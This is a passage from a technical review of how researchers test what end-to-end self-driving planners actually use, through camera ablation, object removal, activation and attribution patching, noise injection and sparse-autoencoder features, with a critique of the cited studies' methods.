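| Memories of earlier drives | 91.1 | 98.3 | 86.0 |
| Nothing | 72.9 | 96.1 | 62.8 |

The planner lost only 2.6 points when it could not see the surrounding traffic. It drove more cautiously where traffic was usually dense, which helped it avoid collisions over the four seconds that NAVSIM simulates. In most of the examined scenes where it stopped for a red light or a crossing, the ego status already showed that the car was braking.

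Löwens and colleagues retrained the planner to use the memories, so their result concerns what NAVSIM requires, not what the original DrivoR uses. DrivoR may respond strongly to pedestrians in its camera images even though it could score almost as well without doing so. On Bench2Drive, memories were a much poorer substitute for cameras, which Löwens and colleagues attribute to closed-loop driving, longer routes and an uninformative starting ego status.

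### Shifting and masking parts of the image

Blanking whole cameras can't show whether the pedestrian matters, so researchers have also edited parts of the image. NVIDIA ran an early test of this kind on PilotNet, a network that turns one camera image into a steering command. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) first combined the activations of PilotNet's layers into a map of the regions the network responded to most. The map highlighted lane markings, parked cars and road edges. Like Mirzaie and Rosenhahn's heat maps, it came from the features alone, so it didn't establish what affected the steering.

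They then tested the map on 200 images by widening the highlighted regions by 30 pixels and shifting them sideways while the rest of the image stayed in place. The steering changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image, and much less when they shifted only the background. The background shift serves as a control because it also leaves visible seams. If the seams alone had disturbed the network, both shifts should have changed the steering. The control would be stronger if the two regions had equal areas. The test also treats all highlighted objects as one group, so it can't show that any particular car or lane marking mattered.

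Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, tested image regions one at a time. Their network divides the image into 200 cells and gives each an attention weight, which scales how much that cell's features contribute to the steering. They grouped the cells with high attention into blobs. In a step they call causal filtering, they masked each blob and measured whether the steering prediction became less accurate. If masking a blob made no difference, they removed it from the explanation shown to the user.

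On two datasets, 62 and 58 per cent of the blobs were spurious. Kim and Canny explain that attention has to pick out every place that might matter, such as bushes where road signs often stand, before later layers determine what is there.

The exact percentages depend on the test. Kim and Canny measured loss of accuracy, so a blob that changed the steering without making it less accurate would count as spurious. They also describe the masking in two ways, as setting attention weights to zero in their introduction and as setting pixels to zero in their method section. Zeroing the weights would change the network's internal values, whereas zeroing pixels puts a black shape in the image, and the network may react to the shape itself. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) avoids black shapes by removing objects from the CARLA simulator and judging attention against the resulting change in driving.

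### Removing objects from real scenes

In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) removed objects from real camera images. They chose one crowded frame from each of 210 nuScenes scenes, detected its objects, and used an image generator to replace each object in turn with plausible background. Their dataset, Counter-nuScenes, contains 3,062 pairs of original and edited images. They ran Alpamayo 1, a VLA model from NVIDIA, on every pair and measured the average distance between its mean trajectories before and after the removal.

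| Removed object | Number | Average shift | Scenes where it caused the largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 m | 9 |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.54 m | 0 |
| Truck | 183 | 0.51 m | 30 |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 m | 41 |
| Person | 604 | 0.46 m | 48 |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 m | 78 |
| Umbrella | 20 | 0.28 m | 0 |

Many of these results make sense. Although traffic lights are small in the image, removing one moved the plan more on average than removing a car. Among the 119 lights whose colour the researchers could identify, removing a red one moved the plan by 0.76 metres, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one.

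Other results are hard to justify as sensible driving. Fire hydrants had a larger average effect than people. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket. In others, a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked as more influential than one stepping into the car's path, and a round roadside fixture ranked above someone crossing the road. Panda and colleagues write that such cases "seem to be the rule, not the exception".

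The rankings were unstable, however. When the researchers ran the model three times with different random seeds, only about 6 per cent of objects kept the same rank, and about 40 per cent of those in the top three stayed there. An object's rank varied by 4.7 places on average. With about 15 objects per scene, random rankings would vary by about seven places, so the rankings contain some signal, but not enough to make any single object's rank reliable.

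Panda and colleagues also report that 49 per cent of removals brought the model's best trajectory closer to the human's path, which they take as a sign that the model uses the scene as a whole. But one would also expect a nearly even split if the shifts were unrelated to the human's path.

The setting was also unusual for the model, because the researchers gave it a single still image from the front camera and blanked the other cameras. A model that normally compares several frames and views may depend on different objects when it has only one image.

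### Checks for object-removal tests

Alpamayo 1 samples its trajectories at random, so two runs on the same image can give different plans. An object's effect has to exceed this noise floor. If individual end points scatter with a standard deviation σ and the researcher averages K trajectories for each image, the difference between two averages has a standard deviation of

σ · √(2/K)

in each direction. With σ = 1 metre and K = 6, this is 0.58 metres, even if nobody has edited the image. Measuring the floor is simple: run the original image many times with different seeds and compare the resulting averages with one another. Panda and colleagues don't report this comparison, so it is unclear how much of a typical shift of 0.35 metres comes from the removed car.

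The test also needs a control edit of similar size. In Counter-nuScenes, the object that caused the largest shift in its scene covered 38,706 pixels on average, while the object that caused the second-largest shift covered only 13,932. The planner may respond more to larger vehicles, but repainting a larger part of the image also changes more of the input. Repainting an equally large patch of wall or empty pavement can separate these explanations. If that shifts the plan as much as removing a bus does, the bus itself wasn't the cause. The strong effect of small traffic lights suggests that size isn't the whole explanation.

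An edited image should look realistic, or the model may respond to flaws in the edit. Replacing a pedestrian with a generated background is better than covering them with a black shape, but it can leave their shadow on the road or remove the kerb behind them. In a simulator, the researcher can delete the pedestrian and render the scene again, though simulated images look less like those from a real camera.

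Removing an object can leave the plan unchanged even if the edit is perfect and the planner uses the object. Suppose a pedestrian is on the crossing and the traffic light is red. Removing only one of them doesn't change the plan, because the car must still stop for the other. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) describes the same problem with two vehicles at a junction and uses an empty scene as its reference instead. Removing objects in pairs would also reveal their influence.

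A shift in metres is easier to interpret when compared with a reference shift from the same model. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports the effect of removing an object relative to that of blanking the cameras.

### Comparing the representation before and after removal

Panda and colleagues also tested whether removing objects from the images changed Alpamayo 1's internal vectors. They compared the vectors for the original and edited images using one minus the cosine similarity, where 0 means no change in direction. The comparison covered the vision encoder, the language model that follows it and the last vector before the part of the model that generates trajectories.

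In the vision encoder, the differences at the removed object's position were negative and about one ten-millionth in size. These values are probably rounding errors, because one minus a cosine similarity can't be negative, though Panda and colleagues interpret them as a sign that the repainted region is more consistent than the original. The encoder's vectors should have changed where a bus disappeared, so a difference of practically zero suggests that the measurement didn't capture the edit.

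The differences in the language model are more plausible. They stayed flat through the first 15 of its 36 layers, then grew to about 0.06 for buses and 0.02 for trucks. The differences for cars and bicycles stayed near zero. At the last vector before the trajectory generator, the typical difference was only 0.0002.

The researchers then sorted the removals by whether this last difference was above or below its median, and whether the change in trajectory error was above or below its own median:

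| | Small change in error | Large change in error |
|---|---|---|
| Large internal difference | 16.9% | 33.0% |
| Small internal difference | 33.1% | 16.9% |

If the internal difference and the change in error were unrelated, each cell would contain about 25 per cent. The internal difference therefore has a modest connection with the output.

Panda and colleagues call the lower right group "silent" and conclude that these objects influence the plan by a path that bypasses the last vector. Random sampling could produce the same pattern, because it can change the trajectory while the representation stays the same. Sampling could also explain why the trajectory generator appears to amplify some tiny differences more than a thousandfold. Measuring the noise floor would show how many silent cases remain after accounting for this variation. Even then, the comparison would show only that the representation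 and the plan changed together, because the researchers edited the image and not the representation.

### Matched scenes with and without an obstacle

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, ran a better controlled test on the newer Alpamayo-1.5. In CARLA, they built pairs of scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. A linear probe on the model's visual representation distinguished the two versions almost perfectly, scoring 0.998, where guessing would score 0.5. Yet 58 per cent of the planned trajectories hit the obstacle, including some in every scene where it was 8 to 12 metres away.

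Most plans at 8 metres included braking, but too late, so the obstacle had some influence on them. At such short distances a car may be unable to stop in time, so the closed-loop tests are stronger evidence. In those tests, the model could replan as it approached, and gentle braking would have been enough. Adding a stationary car to 24 reconstructed real scenes raised the share of runs with a frontal collision from about one in four to about four in five. Repeating the unedited scenes produced no comparable change, which rules out sampling noise.

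To check that the inserted car's appearance wasn't the cause, the researchers also used a vehicle already in the scene and changed only whether it stopped or drove on. In 24 scenes where the model had to brake to avoid the stopped vehicle, it slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with the control run, but still hit the vehicle in 13 of them.

Cercola and colleagues then removed one input at a time on 120 recorded clips. Removing the ego history shifted the plan forwards or backwards about ten times as far as blanking the cameras did, and about 12 times as far on another 120 clips of unusual events, such as roadworks and dense pedestrian traffic. The gap mostly disappeared for sideways shifts, so relative to the ego history, the cameras affected steering much more than speed.

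The planner could brake in time. The researchers left its weights unchanged but, during sampling, penalised trajectories that hit the obstacle, using the obstacle's exact position. The share of such trajectories in the CARLA scenes fell from 58.1 to 14.5 per cent.

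## Replacing or disturbing the representation inside a trained model

An engineer with access to the network's layers can test which part of z changes the plan by overwriting that part and leaving the image unchanged. At the crossing, the engineer could replace only the query that represents the pedestrian.

### Choosing the site and the replacement

The engineer runs the model once on the frame x and stores its internal values, then chooses a site to change. The site can be a whole layer, a few cells of a BEV grid, a single query or one direction within a query. Changing a small site gives a specific result, but information can bypass the site, as in UniAD, whose planner also uses the BEV features directly.

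The engineer then overwrites the site, changing z to z′, and reruns only the later layers with the same ego status and random draw. The effect is the expected distance between P(z, e) and P(z′, e) over many scenes, which is the measure of influence defined at the start. Finally, as a control, the engineer repeats the test with a random change of the same length as z′ − z. If replacing the pedestrian's query moves the plan by 1.8 metres and a random change moves it by 0.1 metres, the query's content probably matters. If the random change moves it by 1.6 metres, the planner may react to almost any disturbance at that site. Because a planner may ignore most random directions in a large latent space, a stricter control is to swap in the query of a different pedestrian who stands in the same place.

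Engineers mostly choose among four kinds of replacement:

| Replacement | What it does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Deletes the stored value | Zero may have a meaning of its own |
| Dataset mean | Inserts the average over many scenes | The average may match no real scene |
| Value from a matched scene | Inserts what the model computed for, say, the same crossing without the pedestrian | The two scenes may differ in other ways |
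| Added noise | Blurs the stored value | The noise may disrupt later layers |

Zero is the riskiest replacement for a value that stores a position. If one number gives a pedestrian's distance to the left or right of the car, setting it to zero puts the pedestrian straight ahead. The car may then brake harder, even though the engineer meant to remove the pedestrian.

The matched-scene version is the standard form of activation patching, which *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes as three runs. In the paper's example, a language model first completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and then "The Colosseum is in". In the third run, the model processes the Colosseum phrase again, but with one internal value copied from the first run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that value helps produce the answer.

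For the crossing, suppose the three-second plan covers 9 metres with the pedestrian present and 24 metres with the crossing empty. The engineer copies the pedestrian's query into the run with the empty crossing, and the plan shortens to 12 metres. The patch has reproduced this share of the difference:

(24 − 12) / (24 − 9) = 0.8

Copying in the opposite direction, from the empty crossing into the run with the pedestrian, tests whether the braking depends on that query. The two tests can give different results if the model stores information about the pedestrian in two places. Inserting it in one place may then be enough to cause braking, while removing it from one place doesn't prevent it.

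Zhang and Nanda also measured how much the choice of replacement matters. They disrupted the key words in a prompt either by adding strong random noise or by swapping in similar words. With noise, the measured effect peaked in a group of middle layers of the language model GPT-2 XL, which suggested that the model recalls facts there, but with swapped words the peak was only a half to a fifth as high. In a smaller model, different components appeared important under the two methods. Under noise, one component that earlier work had found helpful appeared harmful, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model outside the conditions it learned to handle, though they call their evidence tentative. They recommend swapping in similar words. The closest equivalent for a driving model is a value from a matched scene.

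### Estimating many patches from one gradient

Exact patching needs a separate run for every site. UniAD's BEV grid alone holds 200 × 200 × 256 numbers, or about 10.2 million, so testing them one at a time in many scenes is impractical. Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching each number from a single gradient computation per scene.

Let f(z) be one number that describes the plan, such as the distance it covers in three seconds. For a small change in z, a first-order expansion gives

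f(z′) ≈ f(z) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂zᵢ)·(z′ᵢ − zᵢ)

If only the i-th value changes, this becomes

f(z) − f(z′) ≈ (∂f/∂zᵢ)·(zᵢ − z′ᵢ)

The estimated effect is therefore the gradient times the difference in activation. Both factors matter because a planner may be very sensitive to a value that never changes, or almost insensitive to one that changes a lot.

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, apply this to planners that score candidate trajectories, and use the dataset mean as the replacement. They estimate the effect of every feature that a sparse autoencoder has found in the representation, then test the most promising ones exactly. Their exact measure is

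influence of feature i on score h = average over scenes of | f_h(z) − f_h(z with zᵢ set to its mean) |

The absolute value prevents effects in different scenes from cancelling, but this number alone doesn't show whether the feature raises or lowers the score.

The estimate is exact when f is linear in zᵢ. In the earlier example of a planner choosing between braking and keeping its speed, the cost of keeping speed was 10 times the summed occupancy. Lowering one occupancy value from 0.46 to 0.02 reduces that cost by 10 × 0.44 = 4.4, and attribution patching gives the same number. But if f is the distance covered by the chosen trajectory, the gradient is zero, because a tiny change in occupancy doesn't change the choice. The estimate is then zero, even though the exact patch makes the car drive on instead of braking. For a planner that selects among candidates, an engineer should therefore apply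 the estimate to the difference in cost between them.

Saturation causes a similar error. Suppose a planner sets its braking, in metres per second squared, to

braking = min(6, 10·p)

where p is an internal signal for the pedestrian. At p = 0.9 the planner already brakes at its maximum, so the gradient is zero and the estimated effect is zero too. Replacing p with a mean of 0.1 actually lowers the braking from 6 to 1. Starting at p = 0.1 and patching in 0.9 gives the opposite error, because the estimate is 10 × 0.8 = 8 while the true change is 5.

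The error generally grows with the curvature of f and the square of the change in activation, so the estimate is least reliable for large replacements. Motzkus and Bernhard run exact patches only on the features with the highest estimates, which corrects overestimates but may miss features that saturate in most scenes. Running exact patches on a random sample of the rejected features helps find the missed ones.

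### How a patch can mislead

Even an exact patch can give the planner an input unlike any in its training. If the engineer sets one value to its mean while the others still describe a pedestrian two metres from the car, the combination may be one that no real scene produces, even though similar individual values were common in training. The engineer can compare z′ with stored representations from real drives and distrust the result if z′ is much farther from all of them than they are from one another.

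Redundancy can completely hide a representation's influence. Suppose the model stores the gap to the vehicle ahead twice, and the planner uses the smaller of the two values. Both are 10 metres. If an engineer raises either one to 40 metres, the planner does not react, because the other is still 10. It reacts only if both values rise or either one falls. An engineer who raised one value at a time would conclude that the planner ignores the gap, although the gap may determine its speed.

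Testing sites in pairs would reveal effects that single-site tests miss, but 100 queries form 4,950 pairs. Patching a large group first, and dividing it only if the group has an effect, can require fewer tests. In language models, Zhang and Nanda found that patching several neighbouring layers together located a function more sharply than adding up the effects of single layers. Similarly, when Ji and colleagues removed modules from UniAD, removing occupancy and motion forecasting together did far more damage than the separate removals suggested.

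A patch can also produce an effect through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Let z consist of two numbers, a and b. The first stores the gap to the vehicle ahead, but the planner ignores it. The second is zero in every real scene, though the planner would respond to it if it ever changed:

planned speed = s + 0.2·b

Suppose an engineer patches the direction that weights a and b equally. A probe reads the gap perfectly along this direction because b is always zero. The engineer takes a scene with a 10-metre gap, where z = (10, 0), and replaces its component along this direction with that of a scene with a 40-metre gap, where z = (40, 0). The result is z′ = (25, 15), and the planned speed rises by 3 m/s. The planner appears to speed up because the gap is larger, although it never reacts to the gap in real traffic.

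Patching both numbers together reveals the error, because z′ becomes (40, 0) and the plan doesn't change. If patching a single direction has a large effect but patching the complete vector from the same scene has none, the single-direction patch has probably activated an unused pathway.

### Removing the planner's inputs one at a time

*Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* reports the most complete set of interventions of this kind on a driving model. Its model, DriveInsight, drives in the CARLA simulator and combines data from four cameras and a laser scanner into BEV features. The planner also receives nine other inputs, including a map, a list of obstacles and the state of the traffic lights. The simulator supplies these directly, so they contain no perception errors. A query for the car itself attends to all the inputs and produces the trajectory.

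The researchers set each input to zero in turn and let the model drive. The infraction score is 1 when the car breaks no rules and hits nothing.

| Input set to zero | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 | 99.3% | 0.96 |
| Route, as points one metre apart | 20.6 | 29.0% | 0.64 |
| Target point | 32.6 | 47.5% | 0.69 |
| Traffic lights | 49.7 | 81.6% | 0.68 |
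| BEV features | 51.7 | 80.8% | 0.66 |
| Current speed | 88.6 | 93.4% | 0.93 |
| Past speed | 93.9 | 99.6% | 0.94 |
| Map | 94.6 | 99.8% | 0.94 |
| Obstacles | 94.9 | 98.4% | 0.95 |
| Stop signs | 94.9 | 99.3% | 0.95 |
| Command, such as "left" | 96.6 | 99.1% | 0.97 |

The fall from 95.3 to 51.7 is good evidence that DriveInsight's planner uses its BEV features. The planner still had the exact obstacles, map and traffic lights, but they didn't make up for the loss. The researchers randomly hid some of the inputs during training, so a missing input was probably less unusual for this planner than for most. The paper calls the test an ablation and doesn't state that every row used the same trained weights, although setting an input to zero suggests it.

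The small effects are harder to interpret. The researchers conclude that the map, command, stop signs and obstacles are insignificant for the final plan. But the BEV features also contain information about obstacles and road layout, and the route makes a command such as "left" unnecessary, so removing one copy of the information doesn't show whether the planner uses it. Zeroing the obstacle list and the BEV features together, and comparing the result with zeroing the BEV features alone, would test this for obstacles. The test routes may also have made some inputs unnecessary. They appear to come from a benchmark of 32 routes, each only 70 metres long, because the score with nothing removed matches the one the paper reports for that benchmark.

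The researchers' gradient measurements also suggest that the planner uses the obstacle list. The output became more sensitive to this input when an obstacle appeared in front of the car. The researchers didn't multiply the gradient by a difference in activation, so they measured the output's sensitivity to the list rather than the list's contribution to the output. Still, the result is consistent with a planner that responds to the list but can work without it.

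Zeroing either the route or the target point alone had ruined the driving, but editing only one of them hardly affected where the car went. Editing both redirected it, even towards the edge of the road or into the wrong direction of travel. A plausible explanation is that the planner follows the route and the target point when they agree, and that zeroing an input does more than remove information. For instance, a zero may place the target at the car's own position. The route would therefore seem unimportant if judged only by editing it, even though zeroing it suggests that it is the most important input.

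Other edits had the expected effects. When the researchers changed a green light to red in the traffic-light input, the car braked before the stop line. With the speed input fixed at zero, the planned points lay close together and the car crept forward. With it fixed at 10 m/s, the car accelerated but still avoided obstacles. Noise and random gaps in the map input did not significantly increase departures from the road.

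They also masked random parts of the BEV features while the car drove, which made collisions, red-light violations, wrong-lane driving and departures from the road more likely. The paper gives no figures for this test and no control with an equally large disturbance elsewhere. The red-light violations are surprising because the planner still received the state of the light as a separate input. It may need the BEV features to locate the stop line, or the gaps may have disrupted its attention more generally. Masking doesn't always make driving worse. Holtz and colleagues' planner drove better when they hid only the side edges of a BEV grid.

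### Noise between modules

Noise offers a way to test modular models such as UniAD without deciding what a "removed" query should look like. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise*, add a disturbance N to the information Q that one module passes to the next:

Q′ = Q + N

The attack searches for noise that changes the model's final output while staying below a set size, and applies it to the inputs of all the modules. This is a worst-case test. If such a small disturbance moves the plan, then changes to at least one interface can affect the plan in the trained model. This doesn't show that the interface matters in ordinary driving, because the search may find combinations of values that real scenes never produce. Since the noise is applied at every interface, the test also can't show which one moved the plan.

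Adding random noise to one interface at a time is better for that purpose. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test on VAD-tiny, a small version of VAD. The model's planner receives the scene through agent queries and map queries. The test added uniform noise of increasing strength to one set of queries at a time and scored the plans on nuScenes.

| Noise strength | Agent queries: error | Agent queries: collisions | Map queries: error | Map queries: collisions |
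|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 m | 0.44% | 0.74 m | 0.44% |
| 0.5 | 0.79 m | 0.65% | 0.79 m | 0.44% |
| 0.7 | 0.84 m | 1.77% | 1.08 m | 0.49% |
| 0.9 | 0.98 m | 1.87% | 2.35 m | 2.37% |

Both sets of queries influence the plan, apparently in different ways. Noise at a strength of 0.7 in the agent queries quadrupled the collision rate but added only 10 centimetres to the average error. Noise of the same strength in the map queries added 34 centimetres to the error and barely changed the collision rate. This is what one would expect if the planner used agent queries to avoid other road users and map queries to follow the road.

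Noise of 0.7 could be large relative to typical map queries and small relative to typical agent queries, so the noise strengths may not be comparable. Comparing rows with similar errors partly avoids this problem. Agent noise of 0.9 and map noise of 0.7 led to errors of 0.98 and 1.08 metres, but the collision rate was almost four times as high with the agent noise, which a difference in scale alone wouldn't easily produce. The noisy queries may still be unlike anything in the training data, so the size of each effect is weak evidence of how much the planner relies on the queries in normal scenes. A stronger test would replace one agent's query with the query from a matched scene where that agent is absent.

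### Subtracting estimated confounders

Tang and colleagues ran the noise test to support a different kind of intervention, which changes how the model learns. They argue that VAD picks up misleading correlations from its training data. For example, if other cars brake mostly at intersections, the planner may learn to slow down at every intersection, even empty ones. The intersection is then a confounder, a common cause that makes two things occur together.

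Causal inference has a standard correction for this, called backdoor adjustment. Let S be what the planner sees, Y the driving decision and C the context:

P(Y | do(S = s)) = Σ_c P(Y | S = s, C = c)·P(C = c)

Ordinary learning also averages over contexts, but it weights each context by how often it occurs when S = s (P(C = c | S = s)), whereas the adjustment uses how often it occurs overall.

Suppose S means that a nearby car brakes. When it does, the recorded driver brakes 90 per cent of the time at intersections and 40 per cent of the time elsewhere. If 80 per cent of the scenes with a braking car are at intersections, ordinary learning gives a braking probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. If 20 per cent of all scenes are at intersections, the adjusted probability is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50. The correction is valid only if C includes every common cause of S and Y, and the data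 contain each value of S in each context.

No dataset labels all these contexts, so Tang and colleagues estimate them. They run a trained VAD over the training data, collect its queries and group them into clusters. The centres of the clusters, 10 for objects, 3 for map elements and 6 for agents, form a fixed dictionary. They then train a new model from scratch with extra modules. For each query q, an attention step estimates the part b that is predictable from the dictionary, and a learned gate g between 0 and 1 controls how much of it to subtract:

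q′ = q − g·b

A related module corrects the scores that classify objects and map elements.

The step from the formula to the subtraction assumes that a representation is the sum of a causal part and a part due to context. It also assumes that averaging over contexts before the final softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, gives nearly the same result as averaging afterwards. Tang and colleagues describe the method as a tractable approximation of backdoor adjustment, not as proof that the model has identified causes.

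The derivation also has a gap. Its equations include the same average context term in both the adjusted prediction and the ordinary model's output, which would leave nothing to correct. The subtraction makes sense if the ordinary model's term is instead an average over the contexts that usually accompany s. Subtracting that term then gives the adjusted result up to a constant.

In practice, clustering also doesn't separate confounders from causes. A cluster of agent queries may equally represent "cars at intersections" or "cars about to cut in", and a planner should react to the second. The gate has to learn the difference, but the model trains on the same losses as VAD, which reward matching the recorded driver even when the match comes from a shortcut.

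The new model performs better than VAD-tiny. On nuScenes, its average error fell from 0.74 to 0.54 metres and its collision rate from 0.44 to 0.11 per cent. In turns, which are rarer in the data, the error fell from 1.07 to 0.69 metres. In closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, the success rate rose from 14.2 to 19.4 per cent. The extra modules add 4.7 million parameters to a model of 119 million. The average error stayed between 0.53 and 0.58 metres for every dictionary size and clustering method tested. Testing a version with a random dictionary would show whether the improvement came from the estimated confounders or just from the additional computation.

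CausalVAD was trained separately from VAD-tiny, so comparing the two is a training ablation, and even a proven improvement would not show what VAD-tiny uses. Setting g to zero in the trained CausalVAD, rerunning the same scenes and comparing the trajectories would measure how much the subtraction affects its plans.

In Tang and colleagues' noise test, which intervenes on trained models, CausalVAD was more stable than VAD-tiny. At a strength of 0.9, noise in the map queries raised CausalVAD's error from 0.54 to 0.86 metres and VAD-tiny's from 0.74 to 2.35 metres. Tang and colleagues take this as proof that their method has cut the misleading connections. But random noise disturbs both useful and misleading information, and a planner that ignored the map would also be unaffected by this noise.

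They also changed the speed input of both trained models. Setting it to zero raised VAD-tiny's error from 0.74 to 6.94 metres and CausalVAD's from 0.54 to 4.80 metres. CausalVAD's error increased less in absolute terms, but both errors grew about ninefold, so CausalVAD still depends heavily on the car's own speed. The paper's supplement describes VAD-tiny as having no ego-status input, which is hard to reconcile with this result unless the speed enters the network before the planner, for example in the BEV encoder.

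## Switching single learned features off or up

Replacing a query with one from a matched scene can show that the planner uses it, but a query encodes several properties at once. The query for the pedestrian at the crossing may encode position, walking direction and height, and an engineer may want to change only the walking direction. Overwriting a single number in the query rarely works, because one number seldom represents only one property.

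### Why one number rarely has one meaning

Networks often learn more features than a vector has numbers. They store these features as overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. Suppose a latent vector has two numbers and the network uses it for three features:

pedestrian = (1, 0)
red light = (−0.5, 0.87)
car ahead = (−0.5, −0.87)

Later layers can tell the three features apart if only one is present at a time. But a first number of −0.5 could come from either a red light or a car ahead, and setting that number to zero would distort all three features.

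A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover such directions from many examples of the vector. It trains on the frozen driving model's activations in three steps:

a = TopK(U·z)
ẑ = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ
loss = ‖z − ẑ‖²

The encoder U computes a strength for each of m features. TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining strength by that feature's direction v and adds up the results to get ẑ. *Llama Scope* (2024) describes the encoder and decoder in similar terms. Training adjusts U and the directions until ẑ is close to z, without anyone specifying in advance what the features should mean.

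For a red light, z is (−0.5, 0.87). An encoder that has learned the three directions computes strengths of about −0.5 for the pedestrian, 1 for the red light and −0.5 for the car ahead. With k = 1, it keeps only the red light's strength, and the decoder returns the original vector. The engineer can switch the red-light feature off by setting its strength to zero, or steer the model by raising that strength.

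Setting a feature to zero is safer than setting a raw latent value to zero, because TopK already sets most features to zero in every scene. The remaining combination of features can still be one that no real scene produces.

Each recovered feature may also mix several concepts. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, found that keeping few features active at a time and using a wide dictionary helped most in making each feature correspond to a single concept.

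### Inserting the autoencoder changes the driving

Engineers usually switch features on and off by replacing the latent representation z with ẑ, its reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), so the planner works from an imperfect copy. *RAVEL* (2024) points out that an SAE can recover the original exactly only if its reconstruction loss is zero.

An SAE's reconstruction of z can have a small error and still change the model's behaviour substantially. Suppose 99 per cent of the variance in z describes the road and the weather, and 1 per cent describes a pedestrian. An SAE that omits only the information about the pedestrian still explains 99 per cent of the variance, but the planner no longer receives that information.

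*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the average of the 50 vectors from which the robot model π0.5 generates its next movements. The SAE explained more than 95 per cent of the variance, but inserting it into the model cut the robot's success rate from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent. Averaging the vectors had erased the distinction between approaching an object and handling it.

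Motzkus and Bernhard measured how inserting an SAE affects the driving model GTRS. They trained several SAEs on the same latent vector, inserted each one without switching any features off, and computed EPDMS, the extended driving score of the NAVSIM benchmark.

| SAE inserted into GTRS | Variance explained | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.524 |
| 64 features, 16 active | 96.5% | 0.485 |
| 128 features, 32 active | 98.1% | 0.418 |
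| 256 features, 64 active | 99.5% | 0.497 |
| 1,024 features, 64 active | 99.0% | 0.510 |
| 1,024 features, 128 active | 99.2% | 0.552 |

The SAE with 128 features reconstructed the vector better than the one with 64 but led to worse driving. With the last SAE in the table, the model drove better than the original, although the SAE was meant only to copy the vector. Small disturbances to the vector can therefore raise or lower the score, and any effect of switching off a feature has to be judged against that sensitivity.

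An engineer can avoid most of the insertion error by keeping z and subtracting only the contribution of the chosen feature:

z′ = z − aᵢvᵢ

If the SAE's output is added to the original values instead of replacing them, whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct still reaches the planner. In several of the robot models that Grant and colleagues tested, doing this removed the damage from averaging.

### Naming features in a trajectory scorer

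Motzkus and Bernhard studied two planners, GTRS and iPad, that score a set of candidate trajectories and choose the best. iPad predicts one overall PDM score for each candidate, while GTRS has a separate head for each component of the score, such as collisions, progress or traffic lights. The SAE is placed directly before the scoring module, where each candidate has one vector describing both the scene and that candidate's path. So a single camera frame can activate different features for a candidate that brakes and one that drives on.

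The SAE chosen for GTRS has 256 features. GTRS drove better with larger SAEs, but these spread information about speed and route over more features and seemed more likely to memorise individual scenes.

They named each feature by looking at the scenes in which it was most active. They also grouped features that tended to be active together. One group responded to intersections and lane markings, another to following other vehicles, and another to straight roads. They then used heat maps to trace features back to camera pixels. Motzkus and Bernhard warn that these maps can mislead, because a feature may represent something with no specific location in the image, such as the lighting or the car's own speed.

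A feature can be strongly active without supporting the chosen plan. In one scene, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was highly active but counted against the straight trajectory that GTRS selected. A display of active features would have shown that the model had detected a possible left turn, but not how this affected the selection.

Motzkus and Bernhard also removed inputs and checked which features changed. Removing iPad's rear camera left the feature activations unchanged, and they found no measurable gradient from the model's prediction to that camera. Since the features lie just before the scores, this is good evidence that the trained model doesn't use its rear camera to choose among trajectories, at least on this data. They suspect that other models trained on NAVSIM may behave the same way.

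### "Car ahead" features and the traffic-light score

Motzkus and Bernhard used attribution patching and then exact patching to link features to the scoring heads of GTRS. For each head, they kept the links whose influence exceeded a set fraction of the strongest link's influence.

Motzkus and Bernhard applied this to a group of features that are active when a vehicle is ahead. These features were linked to every head, including the one for traffic-light compliance. They attribute the link to a correlation in the data, since a car standing close ahead often means there is a junction or traffic light. GTRS seems to have learned to treat a car close ahead as a sign of a traffic light.

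This explanation is plausible, but the method exaggerates how widely the features matter. Because the threshold is relative, the strongest link to each head always passes, however weak it is. If only "car ahead" features enter the calculation, every head will be linked to at least one of them. The traffic-light link may also have had little effect on which trajectory was chosen, since GTRS already scored 0.9987 out of 1 for traffic-light compliance.

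Motzkus and Bernhard got a more convincing result when they repeated the analysis with candidates likely to hit the car ahead. The same features influenced the two collision heads much more strongly, as one would expect if the features represent the car as an obstacle. Features that only marked a type of scene, such as a queue at a junction, would be less likely to show this increase.

### Switching off three features in GTRS

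Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to improve GTRS by setting three features to zero in every scene. They chose feature 177 because it lowered the output of several scoring heads, and features 59 and 71 because they were closely correlated with it. The scores below compare the model before and after this change, with the SAE in place both times.

| Measure | Features on | Three features off |
|---|---|---|
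| EPDMS | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
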